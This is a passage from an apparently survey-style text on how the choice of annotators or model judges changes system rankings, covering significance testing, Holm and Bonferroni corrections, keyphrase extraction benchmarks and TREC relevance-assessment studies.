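These counts come from fewer labels by the same assessors. Significant differences can reverse when the annotator changes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering nine systems and 33 system pairs. Human votes gave a significant winner for 23 of these pairs. The table shows the results from each model's verdicts on the same 23 pairs.

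| Judge | Significant, same winner | Significant, opposite winner | Not significant | τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 7 | 9 | 0.17 |

When GPT-6 Luna's verdicts gave a significant winner, the human votes favored the same system only half the time. More comparisons would probably not help, because random noise would rarely produce seven significant results in the wrong direction. Haiku and Flash-Lite each had one reversal, which is harder to interpret. Both reversals were on the same pair, so the human votes may have been misleading there. Each comparison had only one vote, and significant results sometimes point the wrong way by chance. In simulations by Urbano and colleagues, this happened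 in about 7% of significant t-tests when the two systems differed by 0.01 in average precision over 50 queries.

Some studies treat the human results as the truth, which makes disagreements look worse than they are. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) counted a "false positive" whenever two search systems differed significantly with GPT-4's labels but not with human ones. With equal numbers of queries, 36% to 72% of the pairs that were not significant with human labels were false positives. But some of those pairs may really differ, and the human-labelled queries (43 to 82 a year) may have been too few to show it. The two sets of labels also covered different queries, and two sets of human labels on different queries would have disagreed on some pairs too. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the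 same rate calculated between two halves of the human-labelled queries.

### Correcting for many tests

Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. If k tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 26% for the six pairs that four systems form. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and about nine or ten would be significant by chance alone even if all the systems were equally good. Testing every pair for a change of lead runs the same risk.

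The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It is simple but strict, and on a small benchmark it can rule out any significant result. With eight documents, the Wilcoxon p cannot be lower than 0.0078, so no result can be significant after correction for seven or more tests (0.05/7 = 0.0071).

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k, the next smallest by k − 1, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the adjusted values are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, so all three remain significant at the 0.05 level, while only the first would under Bonferroni.

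For their TREC comparisons, Otero, Parapar and Ferro used a version of Tukey's honestly significant difference test, which compares all pairs of systems at once. The test shuffles each query's scores among all the systems, then records the gap between the highest and lowest mean scores. It repeats this many times, and the p-value for a pair is the share of shuffles in which the gap exceeded the pair's actual difference in means.

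The same correction for multiple comparisons should apply to both gold standards. If only one set of results is corrected, many pairs will be significant under only one gold standard, even where the annotators' disagreements made no difference. A researcher who cares about only a few pairs, such as those among the top three systems, can choose them before looking at the new labels and correct only for those comparisons.

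### Annotators as a second sample

All the tests so far treat the annotators as fixed, as does a bootstrap interval for τ. If one expert and one crowd worker each label the whole benchmark, a significant change of lead shows that different systems score higher against these two people's labels, but it doesn't show that the same would hold for experts and crowd workers in general.

Suppose A's lead varies by 30 points (one standard deviation) from item to item, and by 4 points from annotator to annotator because of their different preferences. If K annotators each label all N items, the standard error of the lead is roughly

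√(30²/N + 4²/K)

With 900 items, the first term contributes 1 point. A test that accounts only for variation across items would use 1 point as the standard error, but the true standard error with a single annotator is 4.1 points. Adding more items would barely reduce it, while using 16 annotators would reduce it to 1.4 points.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations based on real datasets that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for reliable tests with many common metrics. The simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, so they did not account for annotators who are consistently strict across items.

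Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how raters' individual habits affect significance tests. They used 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated two systems, one of which was worse because they had randomly altered 30% of its responses. With 5,000 ratings in total, the accuracy difference had a p of 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation. When they drew one set of raters for all the conversations, so that each person's habits carried over, p rose to 0.045. In another dataset, one group of people had rated each batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for a significant accuracy difference from 500 to 2,500.

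How to resample therefore depends on who labelled what. When each author labels only their own paper, resampling papers also resamples authors, so an ordinary paired test accounts for variation in both. In the SemEval contest, each student labelled five papers, so a researcher should resample students and keep each student's five papers together. If a few annotators each labelled everything, the researcher can compute A's lead for each annotator and compare the leads between groups. With two or three people per group, this test is unlikely to detect any but a very large difference.

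## Keyphrase systems scored against authors, readers and indexers

Two published experiments each scored a set of keyphrase systems on the same documents against lists from two groups of annotators. In the first, ten methods ranked in nearly the same order against authors' and readers' lists, but in the second, the rankings of nine systems against authors' and professional indexers' lists were nearly unrelated. Two of the nine systems had been trained on authors' keyphrases, which probably explains why a different system came first against each list, but the other seven also changed order a good deal.

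### Authors and readers on full papers

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas ran the larger experiment for *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction*. They used 243 papers from SemEval-2010 and 150 from NUS, another collection of computer science papers. All the papers had keyphrases from both authors and readers. They calculated F1@10 for ten methods, using exact matching after stemming.

None of the methods learns from labelled examples. TF-IDF favours phrases that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas also tried a modified version that keeps only phrases whose words are frequent and appear near the start. KP-Miner and YAKE combine frequency with position and other statistics. SingleRank, TopicRank, MultipartiteRank, PositionRank and RAKE build a network of words or phrases from the document and score them by their connections. RVA compares words as numerical vectors.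 These methods are now outdated. *MUDY* (2026), which introduces a method based on a language model, reports that YAKE, TopicRank and MultipartiteRank score less than half as much as the best system on NUS.

The table gives F1@10 in points out of 100.

| Method | SemEval, authors | SemEval, readers | NUS, authors | NUS, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KP-Miner | 16.8 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Modified TF-IDF | 14.4 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 22.2 |
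| YAKE | 12.0 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 18.6 |
| TF-IDF | 11.5 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| PositionRank | 10.8 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| MultipartiteRank | 9.9 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| TopicRank | 8.4 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| RAKE | 7.4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| RVA | 5.2 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| SingleRank | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

On SemEval, two of the 45 pairs of systems change order when readers' keyphrases replace authors' as the gold standard, with PositionRank falling behind MultipartiteRank and TopicRank. On NUS, the same two pairs change order, as do two others, YAKE with TF-IDF and RAKE with TopicRank. Counting the swaps in these published scores gives a Kendall's τ of 0.91 on SemEval and 0.82 on NUS. KP-Miner comes first and the modified TF-IDF second in every ranking.

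The two PositionRank swaps are probably not due to chance. With readers' labels, MultipartiteRank gains 2.5 points more than PositionRank on SemEval and 2.4 more on NUS. TopicRank gains 2.9 points more than PositionRank on SemEval and 2.8 more on NUS. This close agreement between the collections suggests that PositionRank suits authors' lists better than readers'. The other two swaps lack this support, because the two methods in each pair have nearly equal gains on SemEval.

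The reason PositionRank suits authors' keyphrases is less clear. The method favours words that appear early in a document, and authors may draw many of their keyphrases from the title and abstract. KP-Miner and the modified TF-IDF also favour early phrases, and on SemEval they too gain almost nothing from readers' labels, but on NUS they gain more than any other method.

The methods at the top and bottom of the table raise both values of τ. RVA and SingleRank rank last under either group's labels, though RVA was at a disadvantage because it returned phrases only from the abstract. Without these two, τ is 0.86 on SemEval and 0.71 on NUS. Among the six methods in the middle, it is 0.73 and 0.47. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas conclude that different gold standards produce different rankings, which is fair for the middle of the table, but KP-Miner ranks first under either group's labels.

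### Weak correlations with a stable ranking

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas also compared each method's scores paper by paper. The next table gives the group shift from authors to readers in points, Spearman's ρ between each method's two scores across papers, and the p-value of a Wilcoxon test on the shift.

| Method | SemEval: shift | ρ | p | NUS: shift | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KP-Miner | +0.5 | 0.28 | 0.542 | +5.2 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
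| Modified TF-IDF | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.708 | +5.1 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| YAKE | +1.8 | 0.30 | 0.031 | +3.9 | 0.38 | 0.001 |
| TF-IDF | +1.6 | 0.36 | 0.010 | +5.0 | 0.27 | <0.001 |
| PositionRank | +0.2 | 0.30 | 0.760 | +0.8 | 0.30 | 0.465 |
| MultipartiteRank | +2.7 | 0.34 | <0.001 | +3.2 | 0.31 | 0.006 |
| TopicRank | +3.1 | 0.31 | <0.001 | +3.6 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| RAKE | +3.1 | 0.38 | <0.001 | +2.5 | 0.24 | 0.031 |
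| RVA | +4.3 | 0.28 | <0.001 | +3.1 | 0.40 | <0.001 |
| SingleRank | +1.7 | 0.36 | <0.001 | +1.8 | 0.12 | 0.045 |

The correlations are weak, between 0.28 and 0.38 on SemEval and between 0.12 and 0.40 on NUS. A method that scores well on a paper against the author's list often scores badly against the reader's. The shift is significant for nine of the ten methods on NUS and seven on SemEval. After Holm's correction for ten tests, it remains significant for seven on NUS and five on SemEval, with TF-IDF borderline.

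These results are compatible with a stable ranking, partly because scores on single papers are coarse. Authors listed about four keyphrases per paper in the SemEval test set. With ten phrases returned, each match is worth 2/14, or about 14 points, and KP-Miner averages just over one match per paper. A single phrase that the author left out can halve the score. This noise lowers the correlation across papers but largely averages out over 243 of them.

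Venturini and Kinkel (2026), in *Meaning in Order, Order in Meaning*, also found that scores varied more between documents than between systems. They analysed the scores of eight keyphrase systems on 2,000 documents, using a newer metric. The choice of system explained 16% of the variation, and document-level variation accounted for about 81%.

Many of the shifts are significant because nearly all the methods score higher against readers' labels, but a shared gain does not change their ranking. On SemEval the shifts range from 0 to 4.3 points, while the author-based scores range from 1.7 to 16.8, so only methods with scores that were already close can swap places.

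A system's average score can stay almost the same even when authors and readers chose different phrases. KP-Miner's average on SemEval hardly changes, yet its correlation across papers is the lowest on that dataset. Students listed about twelve phrases per test paper, so KP-Miner's averages correspond to roughly 1.2 matches with an author's list and 1.9 with a student's. The extra matches raise F1, but the students' longer lists lower it by about as much. RVA's matches nearly triple, from about 0.4 to 1.1, so its score rises despite the longer lists. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas take a non-significant result to mean that the scores come from the same distribution, which a Wilcoxon test cannot show.

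### Merging the two lists

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas also scored the methods against the union and the intersection of the two groups' phrases. Union-based scores correlate strongly with reader-based scores across papers (0.80 to 0.90) and moderately with author-based scores (0.48 to 0.67).

The strong correlation is partly built in, because the union contains the readers' list, and on SemEval that list makes up most of it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. KP-Miner's union score corresponds to about 2.6 matches per paper, of which 1.9 are on the reader's list and 0.7 are on the author's list alone. Suppose these two counts were completely unrelated, and each had a variance equal to its mean, as counts of rare independent events do. The correlation between the union and reader counts would still be

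√(1.9 / 2.6) = 0.85

By the same reasoning, the correlation between the union and author counts would be √(1.2/2.6) = 0.68. The observed values for KP-Miner on SemEval are 0.80 and 0.61. So a strong correlation with the union is not evidence that readers' labels can replace authors'. The direct correlations between the two groups, which range from 0.28 to 0.38, are better evidence on that question.

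On SemEval, the union ranks the ten methods exactly as the readers' lists do. On NUS, its ranking is two swaps away from both the readers' ranking and the authors'.

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas consider the intersection too small and strict to serve as a gold standard, and think it may miss some of a paper's topics. The ranking it produces is still close to those based on the authors' and readers' phrases, differing from each by two swaps on SemEval and three on NUS. Phrases that both groups chose also seem much easier to find. If the lists are as long as in the SemEval test set, KP-Miner finds roughly half of these shared phrases, compared with 30% of all the authors' phrases and 16% of all the readers'.

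### Indexers and authors on the same abstracts

Comparing datasets labelled by different groups is a poor way to study the effect of annotators, because the texts differ too. In *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction*, KP-Miner ranks first of nine methods on SemEval and last on Inspec, and SingleRank does the opposite. The two rankings are almost reversed (τ = −0.75). Indexers labelled Inspec, but its texts are also short abstracts, in which few words recur often enough for frequency statistics to work well.

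Gallina and colleagues avoided this problem by using 55 abstracts that appear in both Inspec and KP20k. They scored nine systems on these abstracts, once against the indexers' keyphrases from Inspec and once against the authors' keyphrases from KP20k. The table gives F1@10 and mean average precision (MAP), which gives more credit for matches near the top of a system's list.

| System | F1@10, indexers | F1@10, authors | MAP, indexers | MAP, authors |
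|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 34.6 | 14.2 | 33.3 | 16.1 |
| EmbedRank | 34.3 | 15.3 | 31.3 | 11.5 |
| CopyRNN | 33.7 | 28.9 | 29.8 | 33.8 |
| TextRank | 33.4 | 12.2 | 29.6 | 9.3 |
| PositionRank | 32.9 | 15.9 | 31.0 | 13.0 |
| Kea | 32.5 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 15.9 |
| CorrRNN | 28.6 | 25.3 | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| MultipartiteRank | 26.4 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 13.6 |
| FirstPhrases | 25.8 | 13.7 | 26.1 | 13.2 |

TF-IDF ranks first when scored against the indexers' labels, and CopyRNN ranks first when scored against the authors' labels. The τ between the two rankings, again calculated from the published scores, is 0.17 for F1@10 and 0.00 for MAP, where 18 of the 36 pairs of systems change order.

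One of the two changes in first place has much stronger evidence than the other. Indexers list about ten phrases per Inspec abstract, so TF-IDF's lead of 0.9 points over CopyRNN under the indexers' labels amounts to about five matches in total across the 55 abstracts. CopyRNN's lead of 14.7 points under the authors' labels amounts to about 60 matches, more than one per abstract, and its lead over every other system is statistically significant.

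Gallina and colleagues also report that the average F1@10 falls from 31.3 under the indexers' labels to 17.2 under the authors'. They infer that studies based on authors' keyphrases understate the systems' performance. But part of the drop comes from the different lengths of the keyphrase lists. If the 55 abstracts have lists of typical length for the two datasets, the systems find about 32% of the indexers' phrases and 25% of the authors', a much smaller difference than in F1.

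### Training on one group's labels

CopyRNN and CorrRNN are neural networks that Gallina and colleagues trained on authors' keyphrases from KP20k. When authors' keyphrases replace indexers' as the gold standard, CopyRNN loses 4.8 points of F1@10 and CorrRNN loses 3.3, while the other seven systems lose 17 on average. By MAP, both gain 4.0 points while the others lose 17. Gallina and colleagues removed training documents that also appeared in the test sets, so the two systems had not simply memorised the answers.

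The two networks have another advantage under authors' labels, because only they can produce phrases that do not occur in the text, and authors use many such phrases. This looks too small to explain the result. Do, Bodke and colleagues (2025) found in *ERU-KG* that CopyRNN's top ten predicted absent keyphrases covered only 9.3% of those in KP20k. That is about 0.2 matches per abstract, which would add less than 3 points to F1@10. CopyRNN's score relative to TF-IDF changes by 15.6 points between the indexers' and the authors' labels. Most of that change probably comes from CopyRNN having learned which phrases in a text authors tend to choose.

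Training on a group's labels doesn't always have this effect. Kea also learns from labelled examples, which for Inspec presumably came from the indexers. But it loses 17.3 points when scored against authors instead of indexers, about the same as systems that weren't trained on labelled examples. Kea uses only a phrase's TF-IDF score and where it first appears, so it can learn little about a group's habits.

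Without the two neural networks, τ between the indexers' and authors' rankings rises only to 0.24 for F1@10 and 0.33 for MAP. Training therefore explains the change at the top but not the differences in how the other seven systems rank. Small gaps between scores must account for some of those differences, since six of the seven systems lie within 2.2 points of one another under the authors' labels.

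The small number of abstracts also affects the rankings, mainly the authors'. By F1@10, the indexers' ranking of the seven systems on the 55 abstracts has a τ of 0.81 with the indexers' ranking on Inspec's full test set of 500, which may include the 55. The authors' ranking on the 55 has a τ of 0.52 with the ranking on KP20k's 20,000 test abstracts. Some of that difference could come from differences between the texts, but an author's list has about half as many phrases as an indexer's, so a few matches can reorder the systems more easily.

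Other results also fit the explanation from training, although each group labelled different documents. Do and colleagues compared eleven systems on keyphrases that occur in the text. CopyRNN came first on KP20k, with an F1@10 of 25.7 against 19.4 for the next best, but tied for ninth on Inspec. Gallina and colleagues trained CopyRNN on news articles with keyphrases from professional indexers. It scored 39.3 on other articles labelled the same way, where no non-neural system scored above 11.2. It tied for last on DUC-2001, a set of news articles labelled by readers, with 10.5.

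Do and colleagues trained ERU-KG on search queries, sentences that cite a paper, and titles instead of keyphrase lists. The system matches authors' keyphrases less well than CopyRNN but is more useful for search. Adding its keyphrases to queries and documents raised the share of relevant documents found in the first 1,000 results from 62.1% to 68.5%, while adding CopyRNN's raised it to 63.1%. Training on real queries probably helped ERU-KG in that test, much as training on authors' lists helps CopyRNN on KP20k.

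Changing the annotators may reorder systems less when the systems all learned from the same kind of keyphrases. Boudin and Aizawa found correlations above 0.9 between the scores of published keyphrase generation models on the five most popular datasets, which include Inspec, labelled by indexers, and KP20k, labelled by authors. Most of these models presumably learned from authors' keyphrases, because few datasets are large enough for training and KP20k is the standard one. If the models have similar tendencies as a result, a change of annotators will move their scores together. The rankings in Gallina and colleagues' experiment changed so much partly because it included both systems trained on authors' keyphrases and systems that were not.

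### Keyphrase evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems are still tested mostly by exact matching. In *KPEval*, Wu, Yin and Chang (2023) found that 75 of 76 recent papers used exact matching and 51 used nothing else. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, describes exact-match F1 as the traditional measure and matching by meaning as a recent alternative. In *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation*, Guseva and Mitrofanova (2026) list the evaluation of generated keyphrases among the field's open problems.

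Gaps between the top systems can now be smaller than the effect of changing annotators was in 2019. On NUS, MUDY's F1@10 is 0.3 points higher than that of PromptRank, its closest competitor. When the ten older methods were scored on the same collection against readers' keyphrases instead of authors', the changes in their scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. MUDY and PromptRank use the same language model and work in similar ways, so their scores may change by more similar amounts, but even a small difference could reverse a 0.3-point lead.

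Matching phrases by meaning could reduce the disagreement that comes from wording. Wu and colleagues convert each phrase into a vector and give a system's phrase partial credit for its similarity to the closest phrase in the gold standard, so "neural net" can earn credit for "artificial neural network". Their scores agreed with crowd workers' ratings better than earlier metrics did, by more than 0.15 in Kendall's τ, and varied less when the wording of the gold standard changed. However, the crowd workers rated only how similar the system's phrases were to those in the gold standard, so their ratings support the matching method but cannot show whether the gold standard contains the right keyphrases.

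Exact matching may also have hidden the strengths of general language models. When Wu and colleagues re-evaluated 23 systems, GPT-3.5 did much better than earlier studies had suggested. In 2025, Boudin and Aizawa still described keyphrase generation as one of the few language tasks in which general models had not replaced specially trained ones. Some of the specialised models' lead could come from learning authors' preferred wording, which raises their scores under exact matching.

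Venturini and Kinkel propose a metric that combines similarity of meaning with rank. It scores only as many of a system's phrases as the annotator listed, so a change of annotators would also change how much of the system's output counts. On SemEval, about four phrases would count with an author's list and about twelve with a student's. In one of Venturini and Kinkel's examples, a system returned all three of the author's keyphrases, but in fourth, fifth and sixth place. Its F1 was 0.46, but it scored 0.06 on the new metric. They have not yet checked the metric against human judgements.

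A recent contest for language-model systems shows a larger change at the top of the ranking than the 2019 experiment did. In *SemEval-2025 Task 5*, D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025) asked teams to assign subject headings from a fixed list of more than 200,000 to records from Germany's national library for science and technology. They ranked the teams once by agreement with the headings librarians had already assigned, and again by subject specialists' judgements of the systems' suggestions. Annif fell from first place to fourth, and DNB-AI rose from fourth to first. For the nine teams in both rankings, τ is 0.61, and five of the seven pairs that changed order are among the top four.

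Annif's classifiers were trained on headings that librarians had assigned, while DNB-AI gave language models only 8 to 12 examples without further training. That fits the pattern of CopyRNN and TF-IDF. But DUTIR831, which also trained its model on the library's records, came second both times. The annotation procedure may matter more than training or the choice of annotators, because librarians assigned the original headings without seeing the systems' output, while a specialist reviewing a suggestion can accept a good heading that no librarian had thought of.

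## Document retrieval: low agreement, mostly stable rankings

Search researchers began testing how system rankings changed when different annotators judged the documents in the 1960s, decades before the keyphrase experiments. Annotators usually disagreed a great deal about which documents were relevant to a query, but the rankings stayed nearly the same. More recent experiments have found larger changes, especially when a benchmark has few queries or the systems are built on language models.

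### How a test collection works

A search benchmark, or test collection, consists of documents, queries, and labels that record which documents are relevant to each query. TREC's queries traditionally come with a short description of what the searcher wants to know and a longer narrative about what counts as relevant.

No assessor can read a whole collection for every query. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* describes the usual solution, pooling. Many different systems search the documents, the organisers merge each system's top results (often the top 100) into one pool, and an assessor labels everything in it. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

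Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates that labelling the pool for a typical TREC benchmark still takes six contractors two to four weeks. Usually one assessor judges the documents for each query, so the labels are one person's opinion. Voorhees accepts this because a test collection exists to compare systems. On this view, the scores mean little by themselves, and disagreement between assessors matters only if it changes how the systems compare.

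Cyril Cleverdon tested whether disagreement between annotators changes the ranking of systems on Cranfield II, an early laboratory test of search systems. The people who had asked the questions originally labelled the documents, and three others from aeronautics organisations later judged them again. The systems kept their order, as Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) recount in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*.

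Lesk and Salton in 1968 and Burgin in 1992 both found that scores changed with the assessor but comparisons between systems remained stable. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overlap between assessors was 0.30 in Lesk and Salton's experiment and 0.49 in Burgin's.

### Sampling from all possible gold standards

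Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, repeated the experiment on TREC's much larger collections. The main part used 49 queries from TREC-4 (1995). The person who wrote each query had already judged its pool, and the experiment compared those labels with new ones from two other TREC assessors. If a pool had more than 200 relevant or more than 200 irrelevant documents, the new assessors saw a random 200 of that kind. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part in all. Voorhees dropped one query because an assessor found nothing relevant to it.

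With three assessors per query, ranking the systems once per assessor would use only three of the possible gold standards. Which of the two new assessors counts as second and which as third is arbitrary, and any mixture of the three people's labels would be equally legitimate. Choosing one assessor for each of m queries gives 3^m possible gold standards, or about 8 × 10²² for 48 queries.

Voorhees drew 100,000 of these at random and added three others: the authors' original labels, the union of all three assessors' relevant documents, and the intersection. The next steps were to rank the systems by each gold standard, compute Kendall's τ between the rankings, and count how often each pair of systems changed places. If B(i, j) is the number of sampled gold standards under which system i scores higher than system j, and N is the size of the sample, then

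swap probability = min(B(i, j), B(j, i)) / N

The result is 0 if one system always wins and 0.5 if each wins half the time.

The table shows an invented example with three queries. It gives System A's score minus System B's according to each assessor.

| Query | Query's author | Assessor 2 | Assessor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

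A leads B by 0.18 on average under the authors' labels. B leads under 8 of the 3³ = 27 possible gold standards, so the swap probability is 8/27 = 0.30, which could not be calculated from the authors' labels alone.

On the TREC-4 data, the overlap between the labels of the query's author and those of the other assessors was 0.42 for one set of new labels and 0.49 for the other. The mean τ between rankings was 0.938. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so changing the gold standard reversed about 16 of them on average. NIST reports similar results for other queries and metrics, other types of assessor, and labels that combined several opinions.

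The overlap figures are too high for the pool as a whole. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis of the same data, notes that the new assessors saw 91% of the documents the topic authors had judged relevant but only 14% of the others. They therefore had little chance to find relevant documents that the topic authors had rejected. Extrapolating to the full pool lowers the overlaps to about 0.30 and 0.35. On these estimates, the topic authors judged 8.2% of the average pool relevant. One set of new assessors accepted about half of those documents and added slightly more than they removed.

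The value of τ may also be a little high. Irrelevant documents that the new assessors never saw could not become relevant under their labels. Two randomly drawn gold standards also use the same assessor, and so have identical labels, for a third of the queries on average.

Voorhees's other comparison avoided the shared labels by using judgements that a University of Waterloo team had made independently while preparing its TREC-6 entry. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) gives the overlap with TREC's assessors as 0.33 and τ as about 0.9. Parry and colleagues list a τ of 0.89 for Voorhees's study, which probably refers to this comparison and not to the mean of 0.938.

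NIST later applied the same method to a question-answering test in which three judges labelled the answers to 198 questions. Choosing one judge's labels for each question gives 3^198 possible gold standards, according to the NIST slide *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)*. NIST compared the system rankings from a large sample of these with the ranking from an adjudicated gold standard, which settled the judges' differences, and found a mean τ of 0.956. For ranking the systems, one judge per question worked nearly as well as three judges plus adjudication.

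### Why averaging over queries protects the order

When one assessor rejects a document that another accepted, every system that ranked it highly loses credit. Competing systems often return the same documents, so they share much of the loss, and the shared part doesn't change their order. The rest changes the gap between systems on that query, but changes on other queries may offset it.

As with other random disagreement, a swap becomes less likely as queries are added. Suppose System A leads System B by 0.05 on average over all possible assessors, and the lead on each query varies independently with the choice of assessor, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The chance that B comes out ahead is then 17% with eight queries but only about 1% with 48. Each of TREC-4's 14 assessors contributed to only part of the gold standard, which limited the influence of any one person's taste, as with the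 SemEval students.

Carelessness also tends to average out. Scholer and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical documents that the same assessor had judged for the same query. Among pairs with at least one document labelled relevant, the labels conflicted in 15% to 24%, depending on the collection. In TREC-6, the assessor had judged an average of 133 other documents between the two in a conflicting pair, but only 32 between the two in a consistent pair. Assessors seem to forget or change their criteria as they work, which lowers agreement but does not obviously help any particular system.

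Disagreement affects system rankings more when it depends on what the systems retrieve. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that assessors' disagreement about a document was related to how highly the systems had ranked it. Rankings were less stable when simulated assessors reproduced this pattern than when they changed labels at random.

The same work cites simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which strict assessors left the ranking stable but lenient ones disrupted it. The small share of relevant documents helps explain this. In a pool of 1,000 documents with 80 relevant ones, a strict assessor who rejects half of the relevant documents still leaves a gold standard of 40 documents, all relevant. A lenient assessor who accepts all 80, plus 5% of the other 920, adds 46 irrelevant documents. More than a third of the gold standard is then irrelevant, and systems get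 credit for retrieving those documents.

Rankings can also be less stable when systems depend heavily on human choices. In TREC's tests of document search for lawsuits, people helped select the documents or train the software, and correcting the assessors' errors changed the systems' relative scores a good deal. Such a system partly reproduces one person's idea of relevance, so its score depends on whether the assessor shares that idea.

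### The person who asked and other judges

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of judge. Gold judges were task experts who had written the queries, silver judges were task experts who had not written them, and bronze judges were non-experts who had not written them either. Agreement between the groups was low, but the differences in system scores and rankings were small and consistent.

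Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may be able to stand in for the others if comparisons between systems are treated with some caution, but that gold judges are preferable. Sakai and colleagues read the same study more pessimistically, as evidence that bronze judges may be poor substitutes because they lack context. The two readings fit different uses, because a small, consistent difference does little harm to a rough comparison of many systems but can decide the order of two close ones.

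Sakai and colleagues also review evidence that the query author's knowledge affects relevance judgments. Chouldechova and Mease asked people to choose the better of two pages of Google results. Those who had typed the query chose more reliably than those who had not. Kinney and colleagues found that non-experts gave better labels after reading an expert's statement of what the searcher wanted.

Sakai and colleagues wrote 50 queries for a web search contest and judged the results themselves. Five computer science students in Japan and five professional labellers in China judged the same 10,333 query-document pairs. For each query, they saw a sentence in which its writer explained what they wanted to know. The next table compares the three groups' labels and the rankings of 18 systems by nDCG. The τ values come from 25 queries for which all three groups saw the documents in the same order.

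| Groups compared | Agreement (κ) | τ | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and professionals | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.86 |
| Authors and students | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.71 |
| Students and professionals | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.73 |

The κ values, calculated with partial credit for near misses, do not differ significantly. But about 20 of the 153 pairs of systems change order when the professionals' labels replace the authors', compared with about 39 when the students' labels do. The intervals for τ are wide and overlap, so this contrast is only suggestive, though it recurs with all three of the other metrics in the study.

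Sakai and colleagues think that motivation and experience may matter more than who wrote the query. The professionals spent 41 seconds on each document, the query authors 26 and the students 21. The students' labels also produced less consistent rankings. When Sakai and colleagues ranked the systems on two separate halves of the queries, τ between the two rankings was 0.69 with the professionals' labels, 0.62 with the query authors' and 0.50 with the students'. On these figures, replacing the query authors with professionals changed the ranking less than replacing the queries did.

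The query writers made mistakes too. They had rejected 218 documents that one of the other judges called highly relevant and the other called at least relevant. When they looked again, they decided that almost half of these were relevant. A low τ with the query writers' ranking therefore doesn't measure only the other judges' errors.

### Three languages, three results

*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which systems used English queries to search news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. For a few queries in each language, a second NIST assessor rejudged the pool. The overlap in the table comes from the published counts, with the top two of four grades counted as relevant. The last two columns compare rankings by nDCG@20.

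| Language | Queries judged again | Systems | Overlap | κ | τ | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 12 | 52 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Russian | 8 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 11% |
| Persian | 8 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 18% |

The official Persian assessors found 90 relevant documents for the eight queries, and the new assessor accepted 11 of them. Chinese and Russian have overlaps close to those of the 1990s but lower values of τ, as expected with a sixth to a quarter as many queries. Persian and Russian have the same number of queries, so query count can't explain the difference between them. The much lower agreement on the Persian labels may explain it, but with so few queries, one or two unusual ones could also produce it.

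Lawrie and colleagues conclude that using a different assessor may not change the order of the systems much, though they note that having so few queries leaves more room for chance. This conclusion is optimistic for Persian, where τ was only 0.51 when they scored systems by the share of relevant documents in the first 100 results. Random relevance labels have produced values almost as high on other collections.

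Some of the reversals may not matter, because each team could enter several versions of its system, and Lawrie and colleagues observe that versions from the same team differed little. A swap between two of them would lower τ without changing which team's method looked best. Recomputing τ with only each team's best entry would show how much of the drop comes from changes in the order of teams.

### Judging TREC Deep Learning 2019 again

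Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on the passage collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, one of the most widely used collections in current search research. Its 43 queries come from Bing's search logs and have no description or narrative. Systems search about 8.8 million short passages, and assessors use four grades, from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. These features give assessors more room to disagree than they had in TREC-4.

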